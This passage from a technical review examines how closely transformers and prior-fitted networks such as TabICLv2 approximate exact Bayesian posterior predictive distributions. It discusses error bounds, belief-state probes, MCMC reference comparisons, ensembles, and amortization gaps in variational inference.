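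This network solves two sets of linear equations whose solutions are the mean and variance of the forecast. It would output nearly the exact PPD this way, without representing a posterior over functions.

### Depth, bins and longer contexts

Kang and colleagues bound the error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. For a network with L layers, up to constant factors, it is at most

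e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε.

The first term is the error left by stopping after L layers, where ρ is the factor by which each update shrinks the error. The second comes from the feed-forward approximation. The third is proportional to the bin width, and ε is the probability that the outcome falls outside the range covered by the bins. The errors from too few layers and too few bins are therefore separate, and reducing one doesn't reduce the other.

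In experiments with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, trained networks improved with more layers and with more bins. The error fell roughly as a power law in depth, more slowly than the exponential term in the bound.

A step size that works for short contexts can be too large for longer ones. The updates converge only if η is below 2/(λ + σ²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and grows in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose all the inputs are so close together that every kernel value is about 1. With 128 examples the limit is 0.0156, so a step size of 0.01 works. With 256 examples the limit is 0.0078, and the same step size multiplies the error by 1.56 at each update, or by about a million over 32 layers.

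Normalization, which divides the attention weights at each position by their sum as in ordinary attention, removes this limit. Any step size below 2/(1 + σ²) then works for every context length. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on contexts of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, errors rose sharply without normalization but stayed stable with it.

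A stable calculation can still be too slow. For a common smooth kernel, Kang and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to the number of examples is enough to keep the error fixed, though they don't claim this as a general rule for practical networks. They also trained normalized networks on 64 to 256 examples with 16-dimensional inputs and checked how often the outcome fell inside the 90% prediction interval.

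| Layers | Coverage with 256 examples | Coverage with 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

These experiments give limited evidence about what training discovers, because Kang and colleagues fixed which weight-matrix entries could be non-zero, following the construction, and hard-coded the formula that turns the mean and variance into bin scores. Training had to find good values within a layout already known to work. Even then, one 16-layer configuration had larger errors than shallower networks, which they attribute to a probable training failure. They state that their results do not imply that ordinary training finds this mechanism.

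When the kernel's length scale and the noise level were also unknown, the exact forecast was a mixture of up to nine normal distributions, but the fixed output formula can produce only one. This probably explains why, with 256 examples, the 50% intervals contained 57% to 59% of outcomes and the 95% intervals about 94%. If a single normal distribution is fitted to a mixture with a sharper peak and heavier tails, its 50% intervals will be too wide and its 95% intervals too narrow.

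### Eliminating mappings and tracking hidden states

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, examines ordinary transformers without a built-in solution. In one task, the transformer predicts from a hidden one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols. After 17 pairs, a new symbol has three possible partners, each with probability 1/3, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. In another, the sequences come from hidden Markov models with five hidden states. Each sequence begins with a description of the model's probabilities, so the transformer has to track the hidden state but doesn't have to learn those probabilities.

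The average difference in entropy from the exact forecast was 0.003 bits for mappings and 0.000075 bits for hidden states. The average KL divergence was about 0.0012 bits for unseen symbols in the mapping task and 0.00016 bits for hidden states. The hidden-state KL divergence conflicts with the average total variation distance of 0.018 reported for that task, because a KL divergence that small allows a distance of at most 0.007. The agreement is close, but the last decimal places are unreliable. The KL divergence was larger, at 0.049 bits, in a regression task with three unknown weights.

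The paper also compares transformers with LSTMs, Mamba (a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input), and a plain feed-forward network without attention or recurrence. In a third task, which tests recall, the model sees a list of 16 pairs and must later give the partner of a cue. The first two columns give the average entropy error in bits, and the last gives accuracy.

| Design | Mappings | Hidden states | Recall |
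|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian prediction needs three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs as a hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by content. In their view, only transformers have all three. The results fit this explanation, but only one task tested each ability. Training choices also matter. The transformer's hidden-state error of 0.049 bits is about 650 times that of the paper's other transformer, which has almost the same number of parameters but was tuned for the task. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions about LSTMs to the training procedure they used.

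In the first layer of the mapping network, the keys (the vectors that attention uses to find relevant positions) point in nearly perpendicular directions for different symbols. Agarwal and colleagues interpret them as axes for the competing hypotheses. The average absolute cosine between keys is 0.052, compared with their baseline of 0.082 for random vectors. But independent random directions in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the keys may be little closer to perpendicular than random directions would be.

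In deeper layers, attention concentrates on the possibilities that remain. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by the entropy of the exact forecast, while the attention patterns barely change. Removing any one layer raises the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer is especially important. However, the mapping task only requires a network to rule out the partners already used and divide the probability equally among the rest, not to compute a posterior over all 20! mappings.

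### Belief states in the activations

For systems with hidden states, researchers can look for the posterior itself. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the term belief state for the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Before seeing any tokens, a predictor doesn't know where in the pattern it is and gives 0 a probability of 1/2. After seeing 0 and then 1, it knows that a random bit comes next, so the probability is again 1/2. These two belief states give the same forecast for the next token, but the predictor knows that the token after that must be 0 only in the second case.

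If a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such process, called Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map, called a probe, from its 64-dimensional activations to the exact belief states. The probe recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, and it also worked on data left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled which activations were paired with which belief states, the pattern collapsed to a point.

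Mess3 is a weak test of whether a transformer represents belief states, because its next-token probabilities already reveal most of the belief state, and any good predictor has to compute those probabilities. In a second process, many belief states share the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations of that process followed distances between belief states much more closely (R² = 0.95) than distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). The geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing belief states linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't guarantee the geometry.

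*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the geometry could arise from attention moving information within the space of belief states as the layers build up the final belief state. But finding a belief state in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test for Bayesian updating directly.

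A stronger test is to change the network's represented belief and check whether its forecast changes as Bayes' rule requires. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does this for transformers trained on interacting agents and finds that only some processes can be steered this way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies such interventions to the Mess3 network and argues that probes fitted without regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) tend to select directions that fail the test.

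Results for language models are also mixed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) recovers belief states from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model not trained specifically on these processes. It recovers them more accurately from the activations than from the exact next-token probabilities for every process except Mess3. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe also recovers belief states accurately from the smaller OLMo-2-1B, but the intervention fails completely, even when it replaces the entire activation vector.

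## Prior-fitted networks for tables against sampled references

Most priors for tabular data have no closed-form posterior predictive distribution (PPD), so researchers compare the network with a sampled reference. They draw many latent tasks from the posterior by MCMC and average the predictions under each task. Sampling also introduces error, so a small difference between the network and the reference can come from either one.

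### The comparisons of 2021

Müller and colleagues began their 2021 tests of PFNs with a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, for which exact predictions can be computed without sampling. The inputs had five features, and contexts had up to 2,000 examples. For each context size, they drew 1,000 datasets from the prior and scored the forecast for one held-out example in each. The PFN's average log loss was very close to the exact predictor's, and training on more datasets narrowed the gap. In plots with a single input, the PFN's prediction intervals nearly coincide with the exact ones.

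In the second test, the kernel's length scale, the output scale and the noise level were unknown. Computing the PPD requires an integral over all three, which has no closed-form solution. One common approximation uses only the single most probable setting. Another, an MCMC method called NUTS, samples many settings and averages their forecasts. The PFN had a lower log loss than both. It was more than 200 times faster than the single-setting approximation and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS.

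The third prior was a Bayesian neural network, a small network with random weights that turns features into outputs. The smaller version had 3 features and 5 hidden units per layer, and the larger had 8 features and 64 units. On 100 datasets with 100 context examples each, a single NUTS chain took about 10,000 times as long as the PFN to reach the same loss.

These tests show that a PFN forecasts well with little computation, but the second and third give little information about its distance from the exact answer. A reference with a higher expected loss than the network is also further from the exact answer, so it can't measure the network's error.

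This is one reason Hülskamp and colleagues call the evidence "surprisingly thin". They also object that the priors had few dimensions compared with current ones, that no test used a current architecture at scale, and that the contexts were small. The released code covers only some of the experiments and, in their reading, contains inconsistencies. The context-size objection applies more to the neural-network test than to the fixed Gaussian process, where the comparison with an exact answer used up to 2,000 examples.

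They also discuss experiments from *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024). These use priors over a large but finite set of functions of one input, such as step functions whose heights lie on a grid, so the PPD can be computed exactly as a weighted sum. With up to 100 context examples, the PFNs' mean predictions closely matched the exact ones in most cases. A network trained only on step functions predicted smooth curves, as the exact prediction does because it averages over many possible steps. Longer training improved the match, with diminishing returns. The match worsened as the context became less likely under the prior, and the network began to do something like copying the output of the nearest example.

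### Why current table priors have no computable PPD

TabPFN and its successors train on tables generated from structural causal models. Each is a random graph in which every node computes a function of its parent nodes and some noise. The generator sends noise through the graph and uses the values at some nodes as the table's columns and those at another node as the labels. In a 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues describe this prior as unthinkable for traditional methods.

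MCMC moves between candidate models by comparing their probabilities, which requires each candidate's prior density and its likelihood, the probability of the observed table under that model. If a hidden node influences two columns and the label, the likelihood of a row is an integral over the hidden node's value, and with nonlinear functions this integral has no formula.

Categories cause another problem. If a generator rounds a node to "low", "medium" or "high", a small change in the model can make an observed category impossible, which drops the likelihood to zero. Efficient samplers follow the likelihood's slope, which is zero or undefined at such points. Some generators also use the whole table at once. TabPFN sets its class boundaries from the values in the table, so the rows are not independent given the model. TabICLv2, an open model of the same kind, discards generated tables that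 fail a test of predictability, and a correct likelihood would have to account for this.

The graph is also unknown, and in TabICLv2 it has 2 to 32 nodes. There are 25 possible directed graphs without cycles on three labelled nodes and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, and the number of parameters changes from graph to graph. A PFN avoids these calculations, but PFNs are therefore most useful where nobody can check them exactly.

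### A reference built from 24 chains

In their main experiment, Hülskamp and colleagues take realistic features from TabICL's causal-model generator, which produces tables with correlated, categorical and otherwise irregular columns. They replace its labels with ones generated by a Bayesian neural network, which takes four features, passes them through two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and outputs the log odds of class 1. The network's weights, 369 of them in the wider version, come from standard normal distributions. Because the weights are drawn independently of the features, the likelihood needed for MCMC is the product of the labels' probabilities. A second version of the experiment uses normally distributed features.

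They then trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on these priors for 50,000 steps of 64 tables each. Each table had 16 to 4,608 rows, of which 10% to 90% formed the context. The test used 512 new tasks for each hidden width, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows.

For every task, 24 MCMC chains started from separately trained networks. Each chain ran for 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps and kept every tenth sample, so the reference averages the forecasts of 24,000 sets of weights. After about 12 chains, adding more did not noticeably improve the loss. That is reassuring, but every chain could still have missed the same region of the posterior.

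The reference had a lower log loss than the PFNs, as a useful reference should, but the overall gap was small. PFNs trained on uniformly distributed row counts deviated from the reference mostly at small contexts, while those trained on log-uniform row counts, which favour small tables, deviated mostly at large ones. The frequency of each context size in training explains this pattern well. With uniform row counts, only about 3.5% of training contexts have 64 rows or fewer, while 18% have more than 2,048. With log-uniform counts, the figures are 39% and 4%.

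The error is also unevenly spread over inputs. For the largest PFN, the 10% of inputs with the largest KL divergence from the reference account for 60% to 66% of the total divergence at 64 rows and over 80% at 1,024 rows or more. The worst 10% of tasks account for at most a third. Most tasks therefore contain a few inputs for which the network's predictions are far from the reference.

Hülskamp and colleagues place these inputs near the decision boundary, where the two classes are about equally likely. In support, they report that at 4,096 rows, 80% of the error comes from the 20% of inputs with the smallest predicted probability of class 1. This is very unlikely to be literally true, because the prior treats the two classes symmetrically, so the inputs with the smallest probability of class 0 should contribute just as much. The figure makes sense if it refers to the probability of whichever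 class the network favours.

To judge whether the error could come from the sampling, they compared the PFN with individual chains.

| Comparison with the reference | Uniform row counts | Log-uniform row counts |
|---|---|---|
| PFN's KL divergence relative to a single chain's, 64 rows | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| PFN's KL divergence relative to a single chain's, 4,096 rows | 5.5 times | 11 times |
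| Forecasts outside the range of all 24 chains, 4,096 rows | over a third | over two thirds |

If the PFN were equivalent to a 25th chain, its forecasts would fall outside the range of the other 24 only 8% of the time, so sampling error alone can't explain a rate of one third. But a forecast outside the range can still be accurate, because the chains' forecasts are so close together once there are 4,096 rows. For example, if they run from 0.90 to 0.93 with a mean of 0.915, a PFN forecast of 0.89 is outside the range, but its KL divergence from the mean is only 0.005 bits.

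At large contexts, the PFN also pulls confident forecasts towards 50%. But with 64 or more rows, the calibration slopes of both the PFN and the reference stay within 0.03 of 1, the value for forecasts that are on average neither too extreme nor too cautious. So overall miscalibration doesn't explain the error.

The reference and the PFN are both least reliable near the decision boundary. The chains disagree most there, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference at a single input is due to the network. In total, though, the PFN's error is several times the reference's. The difference in log loss probably understates the amortization error, because imperfect sampling also raises the reference's loss above the exact predictor's. The setting is much simpler than TabICLv2's own prior, which has up to 100 features and 10 classes.

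### Regression, and where the reference fails

For regression, the same kind of random network generates the outputs, and the noise level varies widely between tasks. TabICL outputs 999 quantiles, the values below which the outcome falls with probability 0.001, 0.002 and so on. To compute a log loss, Hülskamp and colleagues had to turn these quantiles into a density. The density between two neighbouring quantiles is 0.001 divided by the distance between them. If the correct distance is 0.002 and the network moves one quantile so that the distance becomes 0.004, this shift of only 0.002 halves the density and adds one bit to the log loss for an outcome in that interval.

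The PFN's gap in log loss comes mostly from this conversion. The PFN nearly matches the reference on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the cumulative forecast with the outcome and needs no density.

The remaining gap at intermediate context lengths comes almost entirely from low-noise tasks, where each example is very informative and so the posterior narrows quickly. On these tasks, the PFN's median is further from the true function than the reference's, and its forecast is correspondingly wider. High-noise tasks show no gap at any context length.

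At the largest contexts, the PFN predicts better than the reference on the same low-noise tasks. The reference gives every chain equal weight, even though with so much precise data, a chain stuck at a slightly wrong function should get almost none. This makes the averaged forecast too wide. Part of the PFN's apparent improvement with longer contexts therefore comes from the reference getting worse.

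Simpler priors allow a check without sampling. *LinearPFN* (2026) covers linear models with interactions, and its network estimates which effects are present and how large they are. On 2,299 datasets small enough for exact calculation, the exact posterior's estimates had a root mean squared error of 0.050, and the network's error was 0.015 (30%) higher. That gap is noticeable, although it concerns estimated effects and not forecasts. On 300 datasets of all sizes, the network's error was 0.009 higher than that of long MCMC runs, 93% of which met the convergence criteria. For nonlinear regression, Luo (2026) reports in *SelectPFN* that a PFN's probabilities for which variables matter are close to those of a posterior computed exactly by enumeration.

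### Optimization, estimation and approximation error

Without a reference, researchers can still study the parts of the amortization error. Hülskamp and colleagues define its three parts by comparing average log losses over the whole prior. For example, a trained network might have a loss of 0.470 bits, while the best weights for its training datasets would give 0.462, the best weights for the whole prior 0.460, and the exact PPD 0.455. The gaps between successive losses are the optimization error (0.008 bits), the estimation error (0.002) and the approximation error (0.005).

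Approximation error can come from the architecture. Müller and colleagues point out that a PFN without information about the order of its inputs can't count identical examples, because attention takes averages, which don't preserve counts. If the PPD depends on that count, training can't remove the error.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) gives the theory of estimation error. For a network of fixed size trained on M simulated datasets, the distance between the best weights for those datasets and the best weights for the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small distance between the weights adds loss in proportion to its square, or to 1/M. Four times as many datasets should therefore halve the distance and cut the extra loss to a quarter. The variance of the network's forecasts also falls as 1/M, and more complex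 networks generally need more datasets to reach the same variance.

This result assumes that training finds the best weights for its datasets. Nagler calls that an idealization, since large PFNs usually train in a single pass and never reach the optimum. Nobody can compute those best weights or the PPD for TabICLv2's prior, so the optimization and approximation errors can't be measured separately.

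### What averaging removes

A different split separates what independently trained networks have in common from what they don't. Take one input, and let p be the exact PPD, q₁ to q_K the forecasts of K networks, and q̄ their average. The KL divergence of each network is

KL(p ‖ qₖ) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log qₖ(y).

The first sum is the same for every network and for the average forecast, so it cancels when we subtract KL(p ‖ q̄) from the networks' mean divergence. What remains is

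(1/K) Σₖ KL(p ‖ qₖ) − KL(p ‖ q̄) = Σ p(y) [log q̄(y) − (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y)].

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The right side is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the networks agree on every outcome that can occur. Averaging the identity over the prior splits the networks' mean amortization error into the error of their average prediction, which they share, and a part that averaging the networks removes.

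Suppose the exact probability of class 1 is 0.70, and two networks output 0.76 and 0.88. Their divergences are 0.0135 and 0.1655 bits, with a mean of 0.0895. The average forecast, 0.82, has a divergence of 0.0613 bits, so averaging removes 0.0282 bits, about a third of the mean divergence. The average forecast is still much worse than the first network's. This is possible because the identity guarantees an improvement only over the mean of the two divergences.

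Measuring the error that averaging removes does not require the PPD. When the outcome is class 1, the average forecast's log loss is 0.0039 bits lower than the networks' mean loss, and when it is class 0, it is 0.0850 bits lower. Class 1 occurs 70% of the time, so the mean gain over many labelled examples approaches 0.0282 bits. This comparison does not reveal the 0.0613 bits of error that the networks share. If both networks had output 0.82, they would have agreed perfectly and still had that 0.0613-bit error.

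Hülskamp and colleagues also use two measures of disagreement that don't need labels. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean KL divergence from each network's forecast to the average forecast, and it is 0.018 bits in the example. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs for which two networks favour different classes. It doesn't detect the difference between the forecasts in the example, because both networks favour class 1.

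### More data and larger networks

Hülskamp and colleagues tested the 1/M prediction by training small versions of TabICLv2 and of nanoTabPFN, a simplified TabPFN, on different numbers of datasets M. They approximated the estimation error at each M by averaging the losses of four networks and subtracting the loss of a network trained on at least a million datasets, which stood in for the best possible weights. This estimate fell as M^(−α), with α between 0.86 and 1.14 depending on the network's design and size, close to the predicted value of 1.

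Disagreement between the four networks fell quickly at first but levelled off beyond about 10,000 datasets. On real tables from the TabArena benchmark, the disagreement rate of the larger TabICLv2 version then dropped only from 9.1% to 7.6%. The rate for nanoTabPFN dropped from 6.7% to 3.7%, a large improvement but slower than 1/M.

All these runs had the same number of training steps, so runs with few datasets reused them. At M = 10,000, the larger version used each dataset about 150 times. The experiment therefore shows the effect of more varied data, not of longer training.

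Larger networks also disagreed less. The table gives results for four TabICLv2 networks of each size. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is in bits, and the results for real tables use up to 1,000 context rows.

| Parameters | Divergence, prior data | Disagreement rate, prior data | Divergence, real tables | Disagreement rate, real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 0.023 | 9.4% | 0.018 | 7.5% |
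| 2 million | 0.022 | 9.2% | 0.016 | 7.5% |
| 7.5 million | – | – | 0.014 | 6.7% |
| 9 million | 0.020 | 8.2% | 0.011 | 5.9% |

Using six times as many parameters reduces the divergence by 41% on real tables, but by only 16% on data from the training prior. On data from the prior, the divergence reflects amortization error alone, while on real tables it also depends on how the data differ from the prior.

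Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement is consistent with optimization error, possibly combined with approximation error, because independent runs reach different solutions and the differences persist with more data. Feder and Urbanke's two four-layer networks are a more extreme case, since they ended with very different losses after identical training.

Most of the gain from averaging comes from a small share of inputs, and little of it comes from confident predictions. Since the error against the MCMC reference was concentrated too, Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that both effects come from inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss. This is plausible, but they measured the two effects on different priors, so the results don't show that the same kinds of input cause both.

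Total error can keep falling after disagreement levels off, because the shared part of the error can still shrink. Hülskamp and colleagues think larger networks probably reduce mainly this shared part.

### Ensembles, up to full-size TabICLv2

The simplest way to remove the networks' individual errors is a deep ensemble, which averages the forecasts of networks trained from different random starting points. Hülskamp and colleagues gave each network its own training data and tested ensembles of eight networks, or four for the largest size, on 30 TabArena datasets. The ensembles' log loss was 1.7% to 3.1% lower than their average member's with 1,000 context rows. It was 1.8% to 2.8% lower with 10,000, which is far more context rows than the networks saw in training. With 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size did about as well as a single network of the next larger size.

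They also tried averaging over different weights near a single solution. One method, IVON, lowered the loss by 0.2% to 2.5% with 1,000 rows but did not improve it with 10,000. Running MCMC from each member of a deep ensemble lowered the ensemble's loss by at most another 0.42%. Most of the removable error therefore comes from differences between separately trained solutions, as one would expect if the error depends on where each training run happens to settle.

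Full-size TabICLv2 has 27.5 million parameters. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight such networks for classification, each for 27.5% of the official number of steps, in three stages with increasingly large tables. The table shows the log loss in bits on 170 real classification datasets from the TALENT collection.

| After training stage | Average member | Best member | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
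| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.518 |

The ensemble's advantage over its average member stays at about 0.004 bits, or 0.8%, while the members improve by 0.013 bits. The later stages have far fewer steps than the first, so this is a limited test of whether much longer training would make the networks' predictions more alike. Giving each member its own preprocessing left the result practically unchanged, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from differences in how the members prepare the data.

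On TabArena, the ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification datasets and its best member on 27 of them. A similar ensemble beat its average member on all 13 regression datasets. On TALENT's 85 regression datasets, however, the best single member had a lower normalized error than the ensemble (0.4536 compared with 0.4548), although choosing that member requires knowing the test results in advance.

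The classification ensemble reached an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between models, of 1552 on TabArena. Its eight members individually scored between 1460 and 1514. The official TabICLv2 model, trained for more than three times as many steps as each member, has a rating of 1575, but the difference between it and the ensemble is within the statistical uncertainty. Because its networks can train in parallel, the ensemble takes an estimated 37% of the official model's training time, but it uses about three times as much total computation for training and eight times as much for each forecast. Four members give about 85% of the gain from ensembling.

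## The cost of one network for every dataset

An ensemble averages several networks, but each network uses the same fixed weights for every dataset. Variational inference fits a separate approximation to each dataset. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using a shared network instead of fitting the same kind of approximation to each dataset separately.

### The first measurements

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap in models that generate images from a hidden code. A variational autoencoder's decoder turns a code into an image. Its encoder, which is the shared network, takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior over the codes that could have produced it. This approximation is usually a factorized Gaussian, a normal distribution with no correlations between the dimensions of the code.

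For one image, let p be the exact posterior, q the encoder's output and q* the best distribution of the same form, found by optimizing its parameters for that image alone. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)].

The first term on the right is the approximation gap, the loss from using a family of distributions that is too simple. The bracket is the amortization gap, which can't be negative because no member of the family is closer to p than q* is. The divergence here is the reverse KL, which has the approximation as its first argument, while the log-loss identity has the exact distribution first.

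Cremer and colleagues optimized a separate q* for each image, using 1,000 training images from each of two datasets of small greyscale images and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They also trained models with a more flexible form of posterior. The gaps are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Images | Form of the posterior | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
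|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST (digits) | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the harder images, most of the loss comes from the shared encoder. Each model has its own decoder and therefore its own exact posterior, so the rows do not compare the two forms cleanly. Decoders also tend to learn posteriors that suit the encoder's form, which keeps the approximation gap small.

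To remove this effect, Cremer and colleagues fixed one MNIST decoder and trained new linear encoders. With a factorized Gaussian, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22. With a normalizing flow, which reshapes a Gaussian through a series of invertible transformations, the gaps fell to 0.43 and 12.86. The flow helped mainly because its extra parameters made the shared network more capable, and only a little because it could represent more complicated posteriors.

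A larger encoder also reduced the amortization gap, for example from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. However, tests on held-out images showed that larger encoders overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues on similar grounds that restricting the encoder can improve generalization. This argument applies less to networks trained on freshly simulated datasets. The gap sizes are also specific to small networks from 2018.

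### Both gaps in a Gaussian example

Suppose two unknown quantities have independent standard normal priors, and each dataset consists of one noisy measurement of their sum. The noise variance is known, and is 1 in half of the datasets and 4 in the other half. If the noise variance is 1 and the measurement is 3, the exact posterior gives each quantity a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3. Their correlation is negative (−1/2) because if one is larger, the other is probably smaller.

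A factorized Gaussian can't represent that correlation. The best one for this dataset has means of 1 and variances of 1/2. Its reverse KL divergence from the exact posterior, called the approximation gap, is ½ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.144 nats.

Suppose a shared linear map computes the means by multiplying every measurement by the same number. The right multiplier is 1/3 when the noise variance is 1 and 1/6 when it is 4. The best compromise over all datasets is 1/4, so the map outputs means of 0.75 here instead of 1. Even with the best variances, this adds an amortization gap of 0.188 nats, bringing the total to 0.331 nats.

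Allowing correlations would remove the 0.144 nats but leave the means at 0.75. The means would be correct if the multiplier could depend on the noise, but the 0.144 nats would remain.

A poor posterior over the latent task can still give good forecasts for some measurements. For a second measurement of the sum, the exact forecast has mean 2 and variance 1.67. The best factorized Gaussian gives mean 2 and variance 2, which increases expected log loss by only 0.008 nats. The linear map's mean of 1.5 brings the increase to 0.070 nats. For a measurement of the difference between the two quantities, the missing correlation adds 0.047 nats and the linear map adds nothing more, because its two errors cancel.

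### Why PFN papers use the term more widely

A PFN's amortization error is its whole distance from the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD). Nearly all of this error comes from using one set of weights for every dataset. The approximation gap, as Cremer and colleagues define it, is close to zero because a PFN's bar-chart output can match the exact PPD for any single dataset almost perfectly when fitted to it directly.

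Papers also differ in what they mean by "approximation". In the linear-map example, the 0.188 nats remain even with the best weights for the whole prior, so Hülskamp and colleagues would count them as approximation error, while Cremer and colleagues would count them as amortization gap.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) isolates a loss of this kind mathematically. A neural process encodes each context example separately and usually averages the results. For a line through the origin with an unknown slope, a standard normal prior on that slope and noise variance 1, the posterior variance of the slope is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the squared inputs. This variance is 0.33 for inputs of 1 and −1, and 0.98 for inputs of 0.1 and −0.1. Both pairs average to zero, so a network that receives only the average input must give both the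 same variance.

In a one-dimensional case with n examples, Young proves that the resulting gap approaches 1/(8n) nats when the data are informative. Averaging products of features as well reduces the gap to the order of 1/n². The proof treats the encoder's features as fixed, but a trained encoder could learn to average the squares too.

Training can also get stuck. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which one part summarizes the dataset and another turns the summary into a posterior. If the summary initially contains no information about some parameter, the second part learns to output the prior for that parameter and to ignore the corresponding part of the summary. The first part then receives almost no training signal to make the summary informative. Adding a loss that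 trains some of the summary numbers to predict the parameters corrected this in all but one of the paper's case studies.

### Sampling the latent task in context

The networks of Reuter and colleagues return samples from the posterior over the latent task. In each, a transformer similar to TabPFN's encodes the dataset, and a second network then uses flow matching, which moves random points step by step until they are distributed like the posterior. Reuter and colleagues trained a separate network with 43.1 million parameters for each of 17 model specifications, using 37.5 million simulated datasets each time.

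Seven of the models are generalized linear models (a family that includes linear and logistic regression) with 5 coefficients and 50 rows of data. Six are factor analysis models, which explain many variables by a few hidden ones, and four are mixtures of Gaussians. The tests used 50 simulated and 17 real datasets. The reference posterior was calculated exactly where it had a formula and otherwise approximated with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that uses gradients.

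Reuter and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish each method's 1,000 draws from 1,000 reference draws. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random pair of draws, one from each set, correctly, so 0.5 means it can't tell the sets apart. They also ran five approximations separately on each dataset: a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak, and four kinds of variational inference. The table compares the network with the best of the five.

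| Models | Network, simulated data | Best of five, simulated data | Network, real data | Best of five, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The network's advantage is largest where the posterior has a complicated shape. In a mixture model, swapping the labels of two components leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior has several peaks, and a Gaussian approximation can cover only one of them well. But the network's score of 0.825 is far from 0.5, so its draws are also easy to distinguish from the reference.

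The network does less well on other measures. On real data, its Wasserstein distance, which measures how far draws must move to match the reference, was larger than that of the best variational method for generalized linear models (0.387 against 0.370) and for factor analysis (0.583 against 0.251). Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the factor analysis case. With 20 or 50 coefficients, the network was no better than the variational methods, possibly because the measures themselves work poorly in many dimensions.

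The network didn't save much time on the generalized linear models either. It needed 108 seconds per dataset on a GPU, compared with 120 for HMC and 10 to 20 for the other approximations on two CPU cores. On factor analysis it took 31 seconds, compared with 248 for HMC. The network's times exclude training, which took between 4 and 15 hours per specification on average. Reuter and colleagues note that a less precise numerical solver might make sampling much faster.

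### Training objectives and architectures

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) compares ways of training such networks. Forward KL training needs only simulated pairs of parameters and datasets, while reverse KL training needs formulas for the prior and the likelihood.

The two objectives can produce very different approximations when the posterior doesn't fit the chosen form. Suppose a posterior has two narrow, equal peaks at −2 and 2. The best single Gaussian under forward KL is centred at 0 and wide enough to cover both peaks, so most of its draws are poor parameter values. The best one under reverse KL covers one peak and misses the other, so its draws are good values but it greatly understates the uncertainty.

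The table gives squared prediction errors for networks that output factorized Gaussians and for methods run separately on each dataset. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a recurrent network, and DeepSets encodes each example separately and pools the results.

| Method | Linear regression, 100 features | Non-linear regression, 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the prior | 202.6 | 831.6 |
| Transformer, forward KL | 45.9 | 680.9 |
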